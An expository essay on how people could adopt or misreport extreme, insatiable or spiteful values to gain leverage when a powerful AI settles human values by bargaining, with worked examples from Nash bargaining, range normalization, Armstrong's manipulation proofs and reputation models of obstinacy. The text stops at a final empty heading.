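# Adopting Extreme Values to Gain Leverage When an AI Bargains Over Human Values

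## How an AI could bargain over people's values, and why extreme values might pay

Value bargaining means deciding what an AI should do through a bargain, real or simulated, among the values of many people. The idea comes from speculation about AI systems so powerful that their choices would shape everyone's future. In most versions, the AI simulates the bargain. It works out what each person would want after much more thought, assigns numbers to those wants, and computes a settlement. If people expect this and the settlement favors certain kinds of values, they have a reason to adopt those values beforehand. The worry is that uncompromising, insatiable or spiteful values would gain them the most.

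### What a person would want on reflection

Extrapolation, or idealization, means working out what someone would want if they knew more, reflected more and understood themselves better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, so in that sense he wants box B.

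Some wishes are harder to correct than those based on missing facts. In an example from the same essay, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. He also sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind and trace how the wish arose would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it, and so would not carry out the killing for him. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists the corrections as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with perhaps some added self-control. It acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should get to control the others.

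Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal to do this for all of humanity and have the AI act on what people's extrapolated wishes would agree on. He meant it as a starting procedure that could be used to ask humanity what should replace it. Arbital's entry describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at machine intelligence, and suggests that people might agree now to do it with a later AI. The incentives to adopt extreme values begin once people expect such an AI, even if it hasn't been built.

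### Where wishes still conflict

Extrapolation would presumably remove disagreements that come from factual mistakes or too little thought, but it might not remove others. The original answer was that the AI should act where people's wishes cohere and otherwise mostly not interfere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would, on reflection, object to a runaway machine turning them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. So the AI would protect people from the machine and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

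That works for pizza, but less well where one side's preferred answer is to leave things alone, as it might be with the treatment of animals. Somebody also has to decide how much agreement is enough. With a high threshold, a small minority can block a cure for ageing that almost everyone wants, while with a low one, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%.

Yudkowsky did not want a headcount. In his scheme a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Coherence increases as people back their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and preventing something takes less agreement than steering towards something specific. (Before the essay was out he had already demoted these rules, on the ground that compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if you have to compromise on how to get rid of it.)

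There is a decent case for giving more weight to stronger wishes. Arbital's entry points out that most people would not get huge benefits from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it without first seizing control of the AI. But any rule that gives weight to strong and settled wishes also gives people a reason to strengthen and settle theirs. Such a rule would undermine one of Yudkowsky's stated aims, which was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions.

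### The parts of a bargain

Bargaining theory offers a more exact way to trade off people's wishes. For example, an AI acting for two people, Ana and Ben, could turn a stretch of derelict coast into a nature reserve, a harbour or a mixture of the two, or leave it as it is.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Derelict | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harbour | 0 | 1 |

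Each column is a utility function, a set of numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers each outcome, including gambles between outcomes. Ana's 0.7 means that she would be equally content with the mixture for certain or a lottery giving a 70% chance of the reserve and a 30% chance of the harbour. Utility functions describe real people imperfectly. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum essay on their use in AI safety, points out that behavioural economists use alternatives such as prospect theory when they need more precision. Some people even prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, which no utility function can represent.

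The disagreement point is the outcome if the parties reach no bargain, and each party measures its gains from that outcome. Here the coast stays derelict, which gives Ana 0.2 and Ben 0.1.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Leaving the coast derelict is not Pareto-efficient, since both parties would prefer the mixture. Tossing a coin between reserve and harbour is also inefficient, because it is worth 0.5 to each party, while the mixture is worth 0.7 to one and 0.6 to the other.

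The Nash solution, after the mathematician John Nash, is the bargain that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

where $u$ is a party's utility from the bargain and $d$ its utility at the disagreement point. The mixture yields 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the coin toss 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and no other lottery over the four outcomes beats the mixture. Much depends on the disagreement point. If the harbour went ahead whenever talks failed, Ben could gain nothing from any deal, and the solution would be the harbour.

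A different approach is to add utilities up. That needs a common scale, because the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit or zero: doubling all of Ana's would describe the same preferences and double her influence on the sum. A rule for putting different people's utilities on a common scale is a normalization. Range normalization scores each person's best attainable outcome 1 and the worst 0, and places everything else in proportion:

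$$u' = \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

If Ana had first written 50, 35, 10 and 0 for the four outcomes, this would turn those numbers into the column above. The two columns add up to 1.3 for the mixture and 1 each for the reserve and the harbour, so the sum and the Nash product pick the same outcome in this case.

### The 2011 exchange

The worry about reshaped values goes back at least to a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, complained that nobody could say what CEV would do because nobody had written down a model of it, even a bad one. *CEV-inspired models* (Armstrong, 2011) proposes a deliberately simple one. The AI predicts what each person would choose in a large range of hypothetical situations. Where the choices are inconsistent, it predicts how the person would resolve the inconsistency if asked.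 This gives each person a utility function. The AI range-normalizes these functions, with the top of each person's scale being an AI that does exactly what that person wants and the bottom an AI that works completely against them, and then adds them together.

A commenter replied that this was not "game-theoretically stable". Anyone who expected such an analysis would have an incentive to "clip or flatten the ends" of their utility function, making it steeper around the amount they expected to receive.

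For example, suppose Ana and Ben have ten identical plots of land to share. Each values a first plot at 10, a second at 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, so all ten are worth 55. An AI that maximizes the normalized sum gives them five each. If Ana stops caring about any plot beyond her sixth, her total falls to 45. After normalization, her sixth plot is worth 5/45, or 0.111, while Ben's fifth is worth 6/55, or 0.109, so the AI gives Ana six plots and Ben four. By Ana's original values, her share is now worth 45 instead of 40.

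Those new values look modest, if anything. Ana gave up wanting land that she was never going to get, and the rescaling magnified everything else. She does better by flattening the bottom end of her scale, though this looks less modest. Suppose instead that she comes to regard any share of up to four plots as no better than nothing, while the fifth to the tenth add what they always did. Her scale now runs from 0 to 21, so each of those later plots counts for more after rescaling, and the sum is highest when she gets seven plots.

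Another comment in Armstrong's thread showed that the same distortion can arise without any scheming. Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob also hates whippings. Because his worst case is so bad, cookies count for less on his scale and Alice gets more of them, even though nobody was ever going to be whipped. A reply suggested discarding outcomes that are not Pareto-efficient before normalizing. That fix has mixed results in the land example. Ana would get only three plots if she had stopped caring about the top ones, but she would still get seven if she had come to despise small shares.

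One participant soon thought the problem might affect every scheme that ignores the causal origins of people's utility functions, and asked whether something like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applied. (By that theorem, any voting rule that involves no chance and has three or more possible winners either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter gain by misstating a preference.) Another wondered how far back the AI would have to trace those origins, and whether a child should benefit if a parent genetically manipulated the child's utility function in the womb.

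### Lying about values and changing them

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about misreporting, which means claiming preferences one does not have. The commenter, however, wrote about modifying a utility function. This is strategic adoption, which means coming to hold certain values because one expects that holding them will bring a better bargain.

An AI that reads minds accurately would prevent people from misreporting their values. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI might work from a complete readout of a person's brain-state, so his hypothetical Fred, who offers a noble reason for a hateful wish, could not deceive it. If Ana merely announced that four plots were worthless to her, such an AI would see that she would gladly take them. But if she had really come to feel that way, the readout would confirm it. This would even help her, because the AI could verify that she wasn't bluffing,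 whereas the other side in an ordinary negotiation might suspect that she was.

Adopting a value is surely harder than lying about one, and people may not be able to do it at will. It is also less clear who profits, because although Ana gains by the values she had at the start, someone who changed more thoroughly might win a great deal for a cause their earlier self would have disliked. An AI could also consult the history of a person's values as well as an accurate reading of their present mind. In the case of Steve, it looks at the history of Fred's hatred. The same inspection of Ana would reveal her reason for despising small shares, which is why some proposals would have the AI examine where values came from.

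### What counts as extreme

Someone can place little or no value on getting less than everything they want. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, another forum essay, describes an agent whose utility doubles with each additional unit of resources. If ten units are at stake, it values five at about 3% of what it values ten, so it would give up a guaranteed five for a one-in-twenty chance of getting all ten. "Concave" agents, by contrast, gain less from each further unit than from the last. According to the essay, they mind sharing less and are easier to make shared plans with.

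Someone who takes up such values can go too far. If Ana came to see the mixed coast as no better than the derelict one, the Nash solution would become a lottery with a 55% chance of the reserve and a 45% chance of the harbour. That lottery is worth 0.55 by her old values, less than the 0.7 she would have had from the mixed coast. If she instead lowered her value for the mixed coast only to 0.45, the solution would be a lottery with an 81% chance of the mixed coast and a 19% chance of the reserve, worth about 0.76 by her old values.

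Refusing to concede is a behavior, so Ana might value the mixture at 0.7 and still turn it down. Bargaining theorists use the term "obstinate type" for a party that insists on a fixed demand regardless of the consequences. A simulated bargain that uses only utility functions cannot represent this behavior unless the refusal is part of what Ana values, for example because she would regard conceding as a betrayal.

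Wanting without limit is different again, since an insatiable person may accept half and then ask for more. How much insatiability helps that person depends heavily on how the AI scales utilities. In Armstrong's thread, someone raised the case of a person who values only the number of paperclips in a very large universe. Under range normalization, the top of that person's scale is a universe full of paperclips, so a single paperclip counts for almost nothing. If the AI added up raw utilities instead, the danger would be a utility monster, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than others do that maximizing the sum gives it everything.

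Finally, people can want others harmed. A 2023 note in Arbital's entry, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing how much leverage this could bring. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Suppose also that the disagreement point is random dictatorship, a rule that picks one person at random and gives them their favourite outcome. For everyone else, the 1% chance of hell then cancels out a 99% chance of heaven, so the people who want hell can demand almost anything in exchange for doing no harm. The note is about people who genuinely want this, not people who use it as a negotiating tactic, but someone who adopted the desire as a tactic could come to hold it genuinely.

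### Four views

Four views of the problem have emerged, and a person could consistently hold more than one. The first is that extreme values can give people an advantage, because the result of a bargaining formula depends on the shape of people's values, and some extreme shapes secure a better result. The second is that reflection would remove this advantage, because people who knew more and understood their own motives would drop commitments they had adopted to gain it. The third, more empirical view is that taking a hard line leads to deadlock, retaliation or a worse deal more often than it wins concessions. The fourth is that the advantage is a design fault, which the rules can remove by using a different normalization, a different disagreement point or a discount on values that people adopted in order to win.

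## How extreme preferences win more under standard bargaining formulas

Suppose an AI has to share a budget between two people by the Nash solution, and neither of them gets anything if there is no deal. One person receives a share $x$ and values it at $x^a$. The other receives $1-x$ and values it at $(1-x)^b$. Both exponents are at most 1. The AI looks for the share that maximizes

$$x^a(1-x)^b$$

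At the maximum, a slightly larger $x$ adds as much to the logarithm of one utility as it takes from the logarithm of the other. So $a/x = b/(1-x)$, and

$$x = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The exponents describe how quickly additional budget loses value to each person. With an exponent of 1, utility is linear, so half the budget is worth half as much as all of it. With an exponent of 1/2, utility is a square root, so a quarter of the budget is worth half as much as all of it. A person with square-root utility gets a third of the budget when bargaining with someone whose utility is linear. If the first person's utility became linear too, they would get half. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, reaches the same two figures in an example with two goods.

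There is nothing very extreme about this yet. The person gains a sixth of the budget by ceasing to be content with a little.

### Going beyond linear

If the AI can use lotteries, raising a person's utility exponent from 1 to 2 doesn't increase their expected share against someone with linear utility. Without lotteries, the person with squared utility would get two-thirds of the budget. That split is worth 4/9 to them and 1/3 to the other person, so the product of their utilities is about 0.15. A coin toss for the whole budget is worth 1/2 to each, which gives a product of 0.25, so the AI tosses a coin. The person with squared utility then gets half the budget on average, which is what they would have got for certain with linear utility. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) points out that when both parties are risk-loving, the Nash solution is a coin toss for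 everything, however much they love risk.

If each person's utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole budget, the Nash solution gives both people at least 1/2. If either had less, shifting a little probability towards giving that person everything would raise the product of the two utilities. For a person with linear utility, 1/2 means half the budget on average, so no opponent can take more than half from them on average.

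A person with square-root utility gets half their maximum utility from a quarter of the budget. An opponent with linear utility gets two-thirds of the budget when bargaining with this person. An opponent who claims the risk-loving utility $1-\sqrt{1-x}$, or a slightly less risk-loving one, can get very nearly three-quarters. Claiming risk-loving utility can therefore win more than claiming linear utility, but only against someone who is easily satisfied.

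### Caution as a weakness

The curve of a utility function also describes a person's attitude to risk, so economists usually state the result in terms of risk aversion. Someone with square-root utility, for example, would be equally content with a guaranteed quarter of the budget or a coin toss for all of it. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent, provided the opponent's ranking of outcomes stays the same. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), later work extended this to any number of parties.

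The theorem also covers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another formula, which gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. In the budget example, the person with square-root utility would get about 38% of the budget under that formula, and switching to linear utility would again raise their share to half.

This theorem compares people whose utilities really differ, not people who lie about them, so it is the most direct support for the idea that changing one's values could help a bargainer. But it requires one person to be more cautious than the other about every possible gamble, and Rausser and Simon (2016) show in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that the result can fail if this condition is relaxed even slightly. They construct bargainers who are more cautious than a rival about all gambles except those that could end in breakdown or something about as bad,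 but who do better than the rival against every opponent.

A person's share under the Nash solution depends on how steeply their utility is rising at the settlement, relative to how much they have already gained there. Suppose someone values shares linearly up to half the budget and cares nothing for more. Against a linear opponent, they still get half. In the earlier land example, Ana won an extra plot under the normalized sum by no longer caring about gains at the top of her scale, but here that neither helps nor hurts. A person does worse under the Nash solution if a small share already largely satisfies them.

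Two further limits matter if the bargain is about something as uncertain as the future. Volij and Winter cite a result by Roth and Rothblum that facing a more risk-averse opponent can be a disadvantage when the possible agreements are themselves gambles, since a cautious person may need better terms before accepting one. Volij and Winter also replace expected utility with Yaari's dual theory, in which people value money linearly but distort probabilities. Under that theory, differences in caution between two risk-averse bargainers don't affect the outcome, and a risk-loving bargainer does worse by becoming more risk-loving. So the advantage depends partly on how the AI represents people's attitudes to risk.

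### When both sides exaggerate

If one person can gain by seeming harder to satisfy, so can the other. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) studied two people who bargain over a single good and can lie about their utilities. It is common knowledge that each prefers more to less, so they can lie only about the shape of their utility curves. If they may claim only risk-averse or linear utilities, each does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other does. Both therefore claim linear utility and split the good equally.

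An equal split is not a terrible outcome. In the budget example, the person with square-root utility raises their share from a third to a half by lying. The person with linear utility has no room to exaggerate further, so their share falls from two-thirds to a half. Gómez describes this as a bias in favor of the more risk-averse person, who has more room to lie.

He sees no reason why liars would limit themselves to risk-averse claims. Without that limit there is no single best lie, and the person with square-root utility could end up with anything from a quarter to a half. Whoever can credibly commit to a claim before the other reports can pick the most favorable split in that range. In Gómez's model, if the two claims are too greedy to be compatible, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

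With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered a class of bargaining solutions that includes those of Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. He showed that, with a technical qualification, any allocation two people could reach by buying the goods with equal incomes at market-clearing prices is also an equilibrium of the lying game, meaning that neither could gain by changing their own report. Two liars can therefore reach a result that many people would call fair. But Kıbrıs warns that outcomes after manipulation need not even be Pareto-efficient.

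There is also a limit to how much one person can gain by lying alone in problems of this kind. With two people, an honest report already secures at least half of the maximum on one's own utility scale, so a lie can at most double it. The same limit holds for any number of people when the goods are divisible and each person's utility is the sum of what their portions are worth to them. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to groups that lie together. However large the group, at least one member can at most double their utility. But if the only requirement is that no member ends up worse off, a group of $c$ can multiply one member's utility by as much as $c+1$, so a group of three can quadruple it.

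### Writing off the compromise

So far everyone has wanted more of the same things. An AI bargaining over values would more often have to choose between different futures, and then people can do more than bend a curve. For example, suppose an AI has to decide what to do with a valley, and Alice and Bob have these range-normalized utilities:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
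| Meadow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Orchard | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Town | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If both are honest, the AI plants the orchard. Now suppose Alice claims that the orchard, the compromise that suits Bob better, would be worth nothing to her. Its sum falls to 0.8, so the meadow wins with 1.3. By their real values, Alice gets 0.8 instead of 0.6, and Bob gets 0.5 instead of 0.8. Alice's claim doesn't change her favorite or least favorite outcome, so range normalization doesn't rescale her other values.

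Bob can likewise claim that the meadow is worth nothing to him. The meadow and the orchard then each have a sum of 0.8, while the forest and the town tie at 1. A coin toss between the forest and the town is worth 0.5 to both Alice and Bob, who would each have been better off with the orchard. But once Alice has lied, Bob loses nothing by retaliating, since the meadow was worth only 0.5 to him. He could even gain a little by also claiming that the orchard is as good as the town. The forest, orchard and town would then tie, and an even lottery over them is worth 0.6 to him.

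The Nash solution has the same weakness as adding up utilities. If failure to agree is worth 0 to both, it also selects the orchard when both are honest, the meadow when Alice claims the orchard is worthless to her, and the coin toss when Bob claims the meadow is worthless to him as well.

### Armstrong's proofs

Stuart Armstrong gave a short proof with pictures that no formula can prevent this if its outcomes are Pareto-efficient and it gives two people in perfectly symmetrical positions the same utility.

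Two people, Xenia and Yusuf, face the possible outcomes (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), where each pair lists Xenia's utility first. The two conditions require the AI to choose (0.95, 0.95). Yusuf then lies and says this outcome is worth only 0.4 to him, so it looks like (0.95, 0.4). The efficient choices now seem to be lotteries between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4), or between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0).

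If the AI picks any real mixture of (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4), Yusuf has gained, because he is really getting a mixture of 1 and 0.95. For example, an AI that wants both to have the same apparent utility would give (0, 1) a probability of 11/31 and the other outcome 20/31. Each of them then seems to get 19/31, or about 0.61. Yusuf's true utility is

$$\frac{11}{31}\times 1 + \frac{20}{31}\times 0.95 = \frac{30}{31} \approx 0.968$$

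His lie raises his own result from 0.95 to 0.968 and lowers Xenia's from 0.95 to 0.61, so she loses nearly 20 times what he gains.

To stop Yusuf from profiting, the AI would have to choose (0.95, 0.4), (1, 0) or a mixture of the two. But this lets Xenia profit in a different problem. Suppose the true outcomes are (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and an honest Xenia gets 0.55. She lies about two of them, presenting (0.4, 0.6) as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) as (0.95, 0.4). The AI now sees the same five pairs it saw after Yusuf's lie, so it has to treat them the same way. What looks like (0.95, 0.4) is really (0.6, 0.4), so Xenia gets at least 0.6, which means that one of the two lies must succeed.

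The proof shows only that someone can gain something in some situation, and Yusuf's gain was tiny. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that the problem can be about as bad as possible, even when the disagreement point is fixed from outside. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows the other person's preferences can bring about any outcome that both really prefer to the disagreement point. The liar does this by claiming that every other outcome is worse than no deal.

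In the earlier example of the derelict coast, suppose that the AI could also build a harbour with a coastal path, worth 0.25 to Ana and 0.95 to Ben. If both are honest, the Nash solution is still the mixture of reserve and harbour, worth 0.7 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben. But if Ben claims that he would rather leave the coast derelict than accept either the reserve or the mixture, the harbour with the path is the only outcome that seems better than dereliction to both of them, and Ben gets 0.95. Ana gets 0.25, barely more than the 0.2 she would have had with no deal.

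Unlike in the earlier cases, the winning preferences here are extreme. Ben has to claim a strong dislike, because otherwise the AI would mix in some chance of the outcomes he pretends to hate. For the lie to work fully, the gap he claims between the derelict coast and the reserve below it must be at least 14 times the gap he claims between the harbour with the path and the derelict coast (eight times is enough for the mixture).

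*Lying in negotiations* gives a more general version. An outcome is admissible if the honest person would reach it with some possible bargaining partner. The liar picks the admissible outcome they like best and claims to be a partner who would lead to it. This works for any bargaining solution that depends only on the disagreement point and the two utility functions. The liar gains nothing if no admissible outcome is better for them than the result of honesty, as under random dictatorship, but Armstrong thinks such rules give up most of the gains from trade.

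This is consistent with the limit on how much a liar can gain when people divide goods, because in those problems nobody can claim that receiving something is worse than receiving nothing. Ben can make that kind of claim about a nature reserve. In a bargain over values, such claims would be common and often sincere, because people object to some futures on principle.

### Less knowledge, other liars and more people

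Armstrong's strongest result assumes that the liar knows the other person's utilities, that the other person is honest, and that only two people are involved.

Writing off a compromise without knowing what the other side wants is risky. If the meadow were worth only 0.1 to Bob instead of 0.5, Alice's claim that the orchard is worthless would no longer get her the meadow. The forest and the town would tie, and the coin toss would be worth 0.5 to her, less than the 0.6 she could have had by being honest. Someone choosing values years before an AI runs its bargain would face this problem on a much larger scale, because they would have to guess what other people will want and which compromises will be close to winning.

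Some exaggerations work without that knowledge. In Crawford and Varian's model, reporting a linear utility function is best whatever the other person wants. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) shows that, for any number of people, every rule that always maximizes the product of utilities when handing out indivisible items is "obviously manipulable". Roughly, someone can find a lie whose best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or whose worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty, without knowing what anyone else will report. Some rules that maximize the sum of utilities are not obviously manipulable.

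When preferences are hidden, the way people want to misrepresent them can even reverse. In a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, where neither side is sure how cautious the other is, the economist Martin Osborne found that a person may want to seem more risk-averse than they are. This matters less for a simulated bargain if the AI can read everyone's utilities, but it is a reason not to apply the Nash results to ordinary negotiations.

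If the opponent lies too, the gains can disappear. Armstrong notes that when both sides claim that everything except their preferred deal is worse than no deal, they usually end up with no deal. Ana and Ben would be left with the derelict coast. That risk gives both of them good reason to want a rule against such claims, but little reason to be honest unilaterally.

Armstrong suggests that having many parties might help, because it is harder to invent one false utility function that exploits all of them. But lying still works in some bargains with more people. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example under the Nash solution where one person raises their utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting, even though each person can only mark items as worth 1 or 0.

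When an AI adds or averages what people report, having more people doesn't seem to make their reports more moderate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, analyze a rule that averages everyone's reported positions, when each person wants the average to be as close as possible to their own target. Suppose three people want settings of 20, 30 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Honest reports would average 30, but in equilibrium they report 0, 0 and 100, which average about 33.

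The paper proves that, if everyone's target is different, at most one person in equilibrium reports a position short of the end of the scale, however many people take part. If someone does, the average of the reports equals that person's target. People can reach such an equilibrium by taking turns adjusting to each other's latest reports, without knowing anyone else's target. A similar result holds when people have only a rough idea of the others' targets.

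Elections show a related pattern. In *Overstating*, Nuñez and Laslier (2010) find that strategic voters who can express the strength of their preferences overstate it in large elections with several candidates, though voters in small electorates may not. *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that two voting rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots, so a fine scale of grades may achieve no more than a choice between top and bottom marks.

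But one person gains little by exaggerating, because one report barely changes an average over billions of people. That small gain may be enough to tempt someone to report a more extreme preference, but it is a weak reason to change their whole outlook. A movement that shaped the values of millions would have much more to gain.

### From false reports to real values

The bargaining formulas take only numbers as input, so a sincere preference has the same effect as a faked one with the same numbers. If falsely claiming that an orchard is worthless would win Alice the meadow, then really finding it worthless would too, and the same is true of Ben's hatred of the nature reserve. Armstrong's proofs therefore also apply to people who adopt values, provided that they measure their gains by their original values, which may not be the right measure. One of his suggested defenses works less well against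 them. He proposes inspecting the other side's code, history and reactions to find out what it really wants, but an accurate reading would only confirm a sincere preference, such as Ana's contempt for small shares of land.

The equilibrium results of Crawford and Varian, Sobel, and Li and colleagues need more care when applied to adopted values, because they assume that people keep their original aims while choosing what to report. The comparable case would be one in which everyone freely chooses their future values in advance, with their present aims in mind. Someone whose values have already changed may not want to adjust them again. If Ana becomes a sincere zealot for nature reserves and then learns that a milder attitude would have served her old aims better, those aims no longer give her a reason to soften.

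Mutual exaggeration also does a different kind of damage when both people really adopt the exaggerated values. If Alice and Bob only lied about their values and ended up with a coin toss between forest and town, both still prefer the orchard and can go back to the AI and ask for it. If their values have really changed, the orchard is now worth nothing to Alice, and the meadow is worth nothing to Bob. The coin toss is Pareto-efficient under their new values, so the AI has no better compromise to offer.

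## Why a reputation for stubbornness can pay

Bargaining formulas leave out much of how people negotiate, such as refusing to concede, walking out or waiting for the other side to tire. An AI that simulated a negotiation instead of calculating a settlement from a formula would have to decide how stubborn each simulated person is. Being stubborn could then get a person a better settlement, whatever the shape of their utility curve.

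The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a particular buyer and no more than $16,000 to anyone else, so the seller would like to hold out for nearly $20,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even a dollar more would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

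A change of values could have the same effect as the bet. If the buyer came to hate paying more than $16,000 as much as he would hate losing $5,000, he would bargain in the same way. Either commitment works only if the seller knows about it, believes the buyer can't undo it, and hasn't made a similar one.

### A small chance of obstinacy

Usually neither side can be sure whether the other is committed to its demand or only pretending to be. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this doubt. Suppose Ana and Ben have to share a budget, and each demands 60% of it. One of them has to give way and accept the remaining 40%. Both lose by waiting because they discount the future at 5% a year.

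Ana and Ben are each probably flexible, meaning willing to give in if that is the best option left. But there is a small chance that either one is obstinate and will hold out for 0.6 however long the dispute lasts. Each knows these chances but not the other's type. A flexible person can therefore imitate an obstinate one and hope that the other side gives in first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

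Neither offers to split the budget equally, because an obstinate person would never do so. If Ana made that offer, Ben would learn that she is flexible, but she still wouldn't know whether he is. He would do best to keep insisting on 0.6, and she would gain nothing from further delay. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, revealing one's flexibility amounts to conceding, and the order and timing of offers don't affect the outcome.

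The game theorist Roger Myerson found that if only one side in a bargain might be obstinate and offers are frequent, the other side accepts the obstinate demand almost immediately, however small the chance that the obstinacy is real.

These results depend on obstinate types never bending. Abreu and Gul give an example of a type that demands a certain share but would settle for 80% of it. A flexible opponent could offer the 80% to find out who they were facing, and the details of the negotiation might then matter after all.

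### How fast people give in

Ben could concede now and take 0.4. If he waits a little longer, he loses some interest on that 0.4, but Ana might concede in the meantime, which would give him 0.6 instead. In equilibrium these balance, because otherwise he would either concede at once or never concede. Write $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ for the two demands, $r_B$ for Ben's discount rate and $\lambda_A$ for the rate at which Ana concedes. Over a short time $dt$, his cost of waiting equals his expected gain when

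$$r_B(1-\alpha_A)\,dt = \lambda_A(\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1)\,dt$$

so that

$$\lambda_A = \frac{r_B(1-\alpha_A)}{\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1}$$

In the example, Ben loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 a year by waiting and would gain 0.2 if Ana conceded. He is indifferent between waiting and conceding if she concedes at a rate of 0.1, or about a 10% chance each year. Ana's rate depends on Ben's impatience, not her own, because it has to be just high enough to keep him willing to wait. The same calculation for Ana gives a rate of 0.1 for Ben.

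Only flexible people ever concede, so the longer Ana holds out, the more likely it is that she is obstinate. If she doesn't concede at the very start, the chance that she is still holding out after $t$ years is $e^{-0.1t}$. Suppose her chance of being obstinate was 10% to begin with. Her chance of still holding out falls to 10% after about 23 years, and by then every flexible Ana would have given in. In general, this point comes after

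$$T_A = \frac{-\ln z_A}{\lambda_A}$$

years, where $z_A$ is the initial chance that she is obstinate.

### Who gives in at the start

Now suppose that Ben's chance of being obstinate is only 1%. By the same formula, he would need 46 years to prove himself obstinate, twice as long as Ana. But they must both reach that point at the same time. If Ana could prove herself obstinate in year 23 while Ben might still be flexible, a flexible Ben would surrender that day. Expecting this, Ana would stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of concession that keeps Ben waiting.

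The only way to bring the two dates together is for Ben to give in at the very start with a probability of

$$1-z_Be^{\lambda_BT_A} = 1-0.01\times 10 = 0.9$$

That leaves a 10% chance that Ben is still holding out a moment later, which includes the 1% chance that he is obstinate. So if he does hold out, the probability that he is obstinate rises from 1% to 10%, the same as Ana's, and the war of attrition continues on equal terms.

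A flexible Ana has a 0.9 chance of getting 0.6 because Ben concedes at once. If he doesn't, she can do no better than the 0.4 she would get by conceding herself. Her expected share is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, while a flexible Ben's is 0.40. The nine-point difference in reputation is thus worth 0.18 of the budget to Ana.

If both have a 10% chance of being obstinate, neither gives in at the start, and each expects only 0.40. Splitting the budget immediately would have given them 0.5 each, so a fifth of its value is lost. Abreu and Gul put the loss in the symmetric case at slightly more than $2\alpha-1$, or 0.2 here, because obstinate people do a little worse than flexible ones. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, since the chance that both are obstinate and never agree is only 1%.

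The same formulas show what happens if Ana is greedier and demands 0.8:

| Ana's demand | Ana's chance of obstinacy | Ben's demand | Ben's chance of obstinacy | Chance of conceding at once | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.6 | 1% | Ben, 90% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.6 | 10% | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.6 | 1% | Neither | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.6 | 10% | Ana, 68% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

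When Ben's reputation is weak, Ana loses everything she had gained from her stronger reputation if she raises her demand from 0.6 to 0.8. Conceding to the higher demand would leave Ben only 0.2, so he loses little by waiting. Ana then needs to concede only rarely to keep him in the dispute, so her refusal to concede becomes weaker evidence that she is obstinate. In this model, a reputation for stubbornness helps most when the stubborn demand is fairly modest.

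### Seeming obstinate and being obstinate

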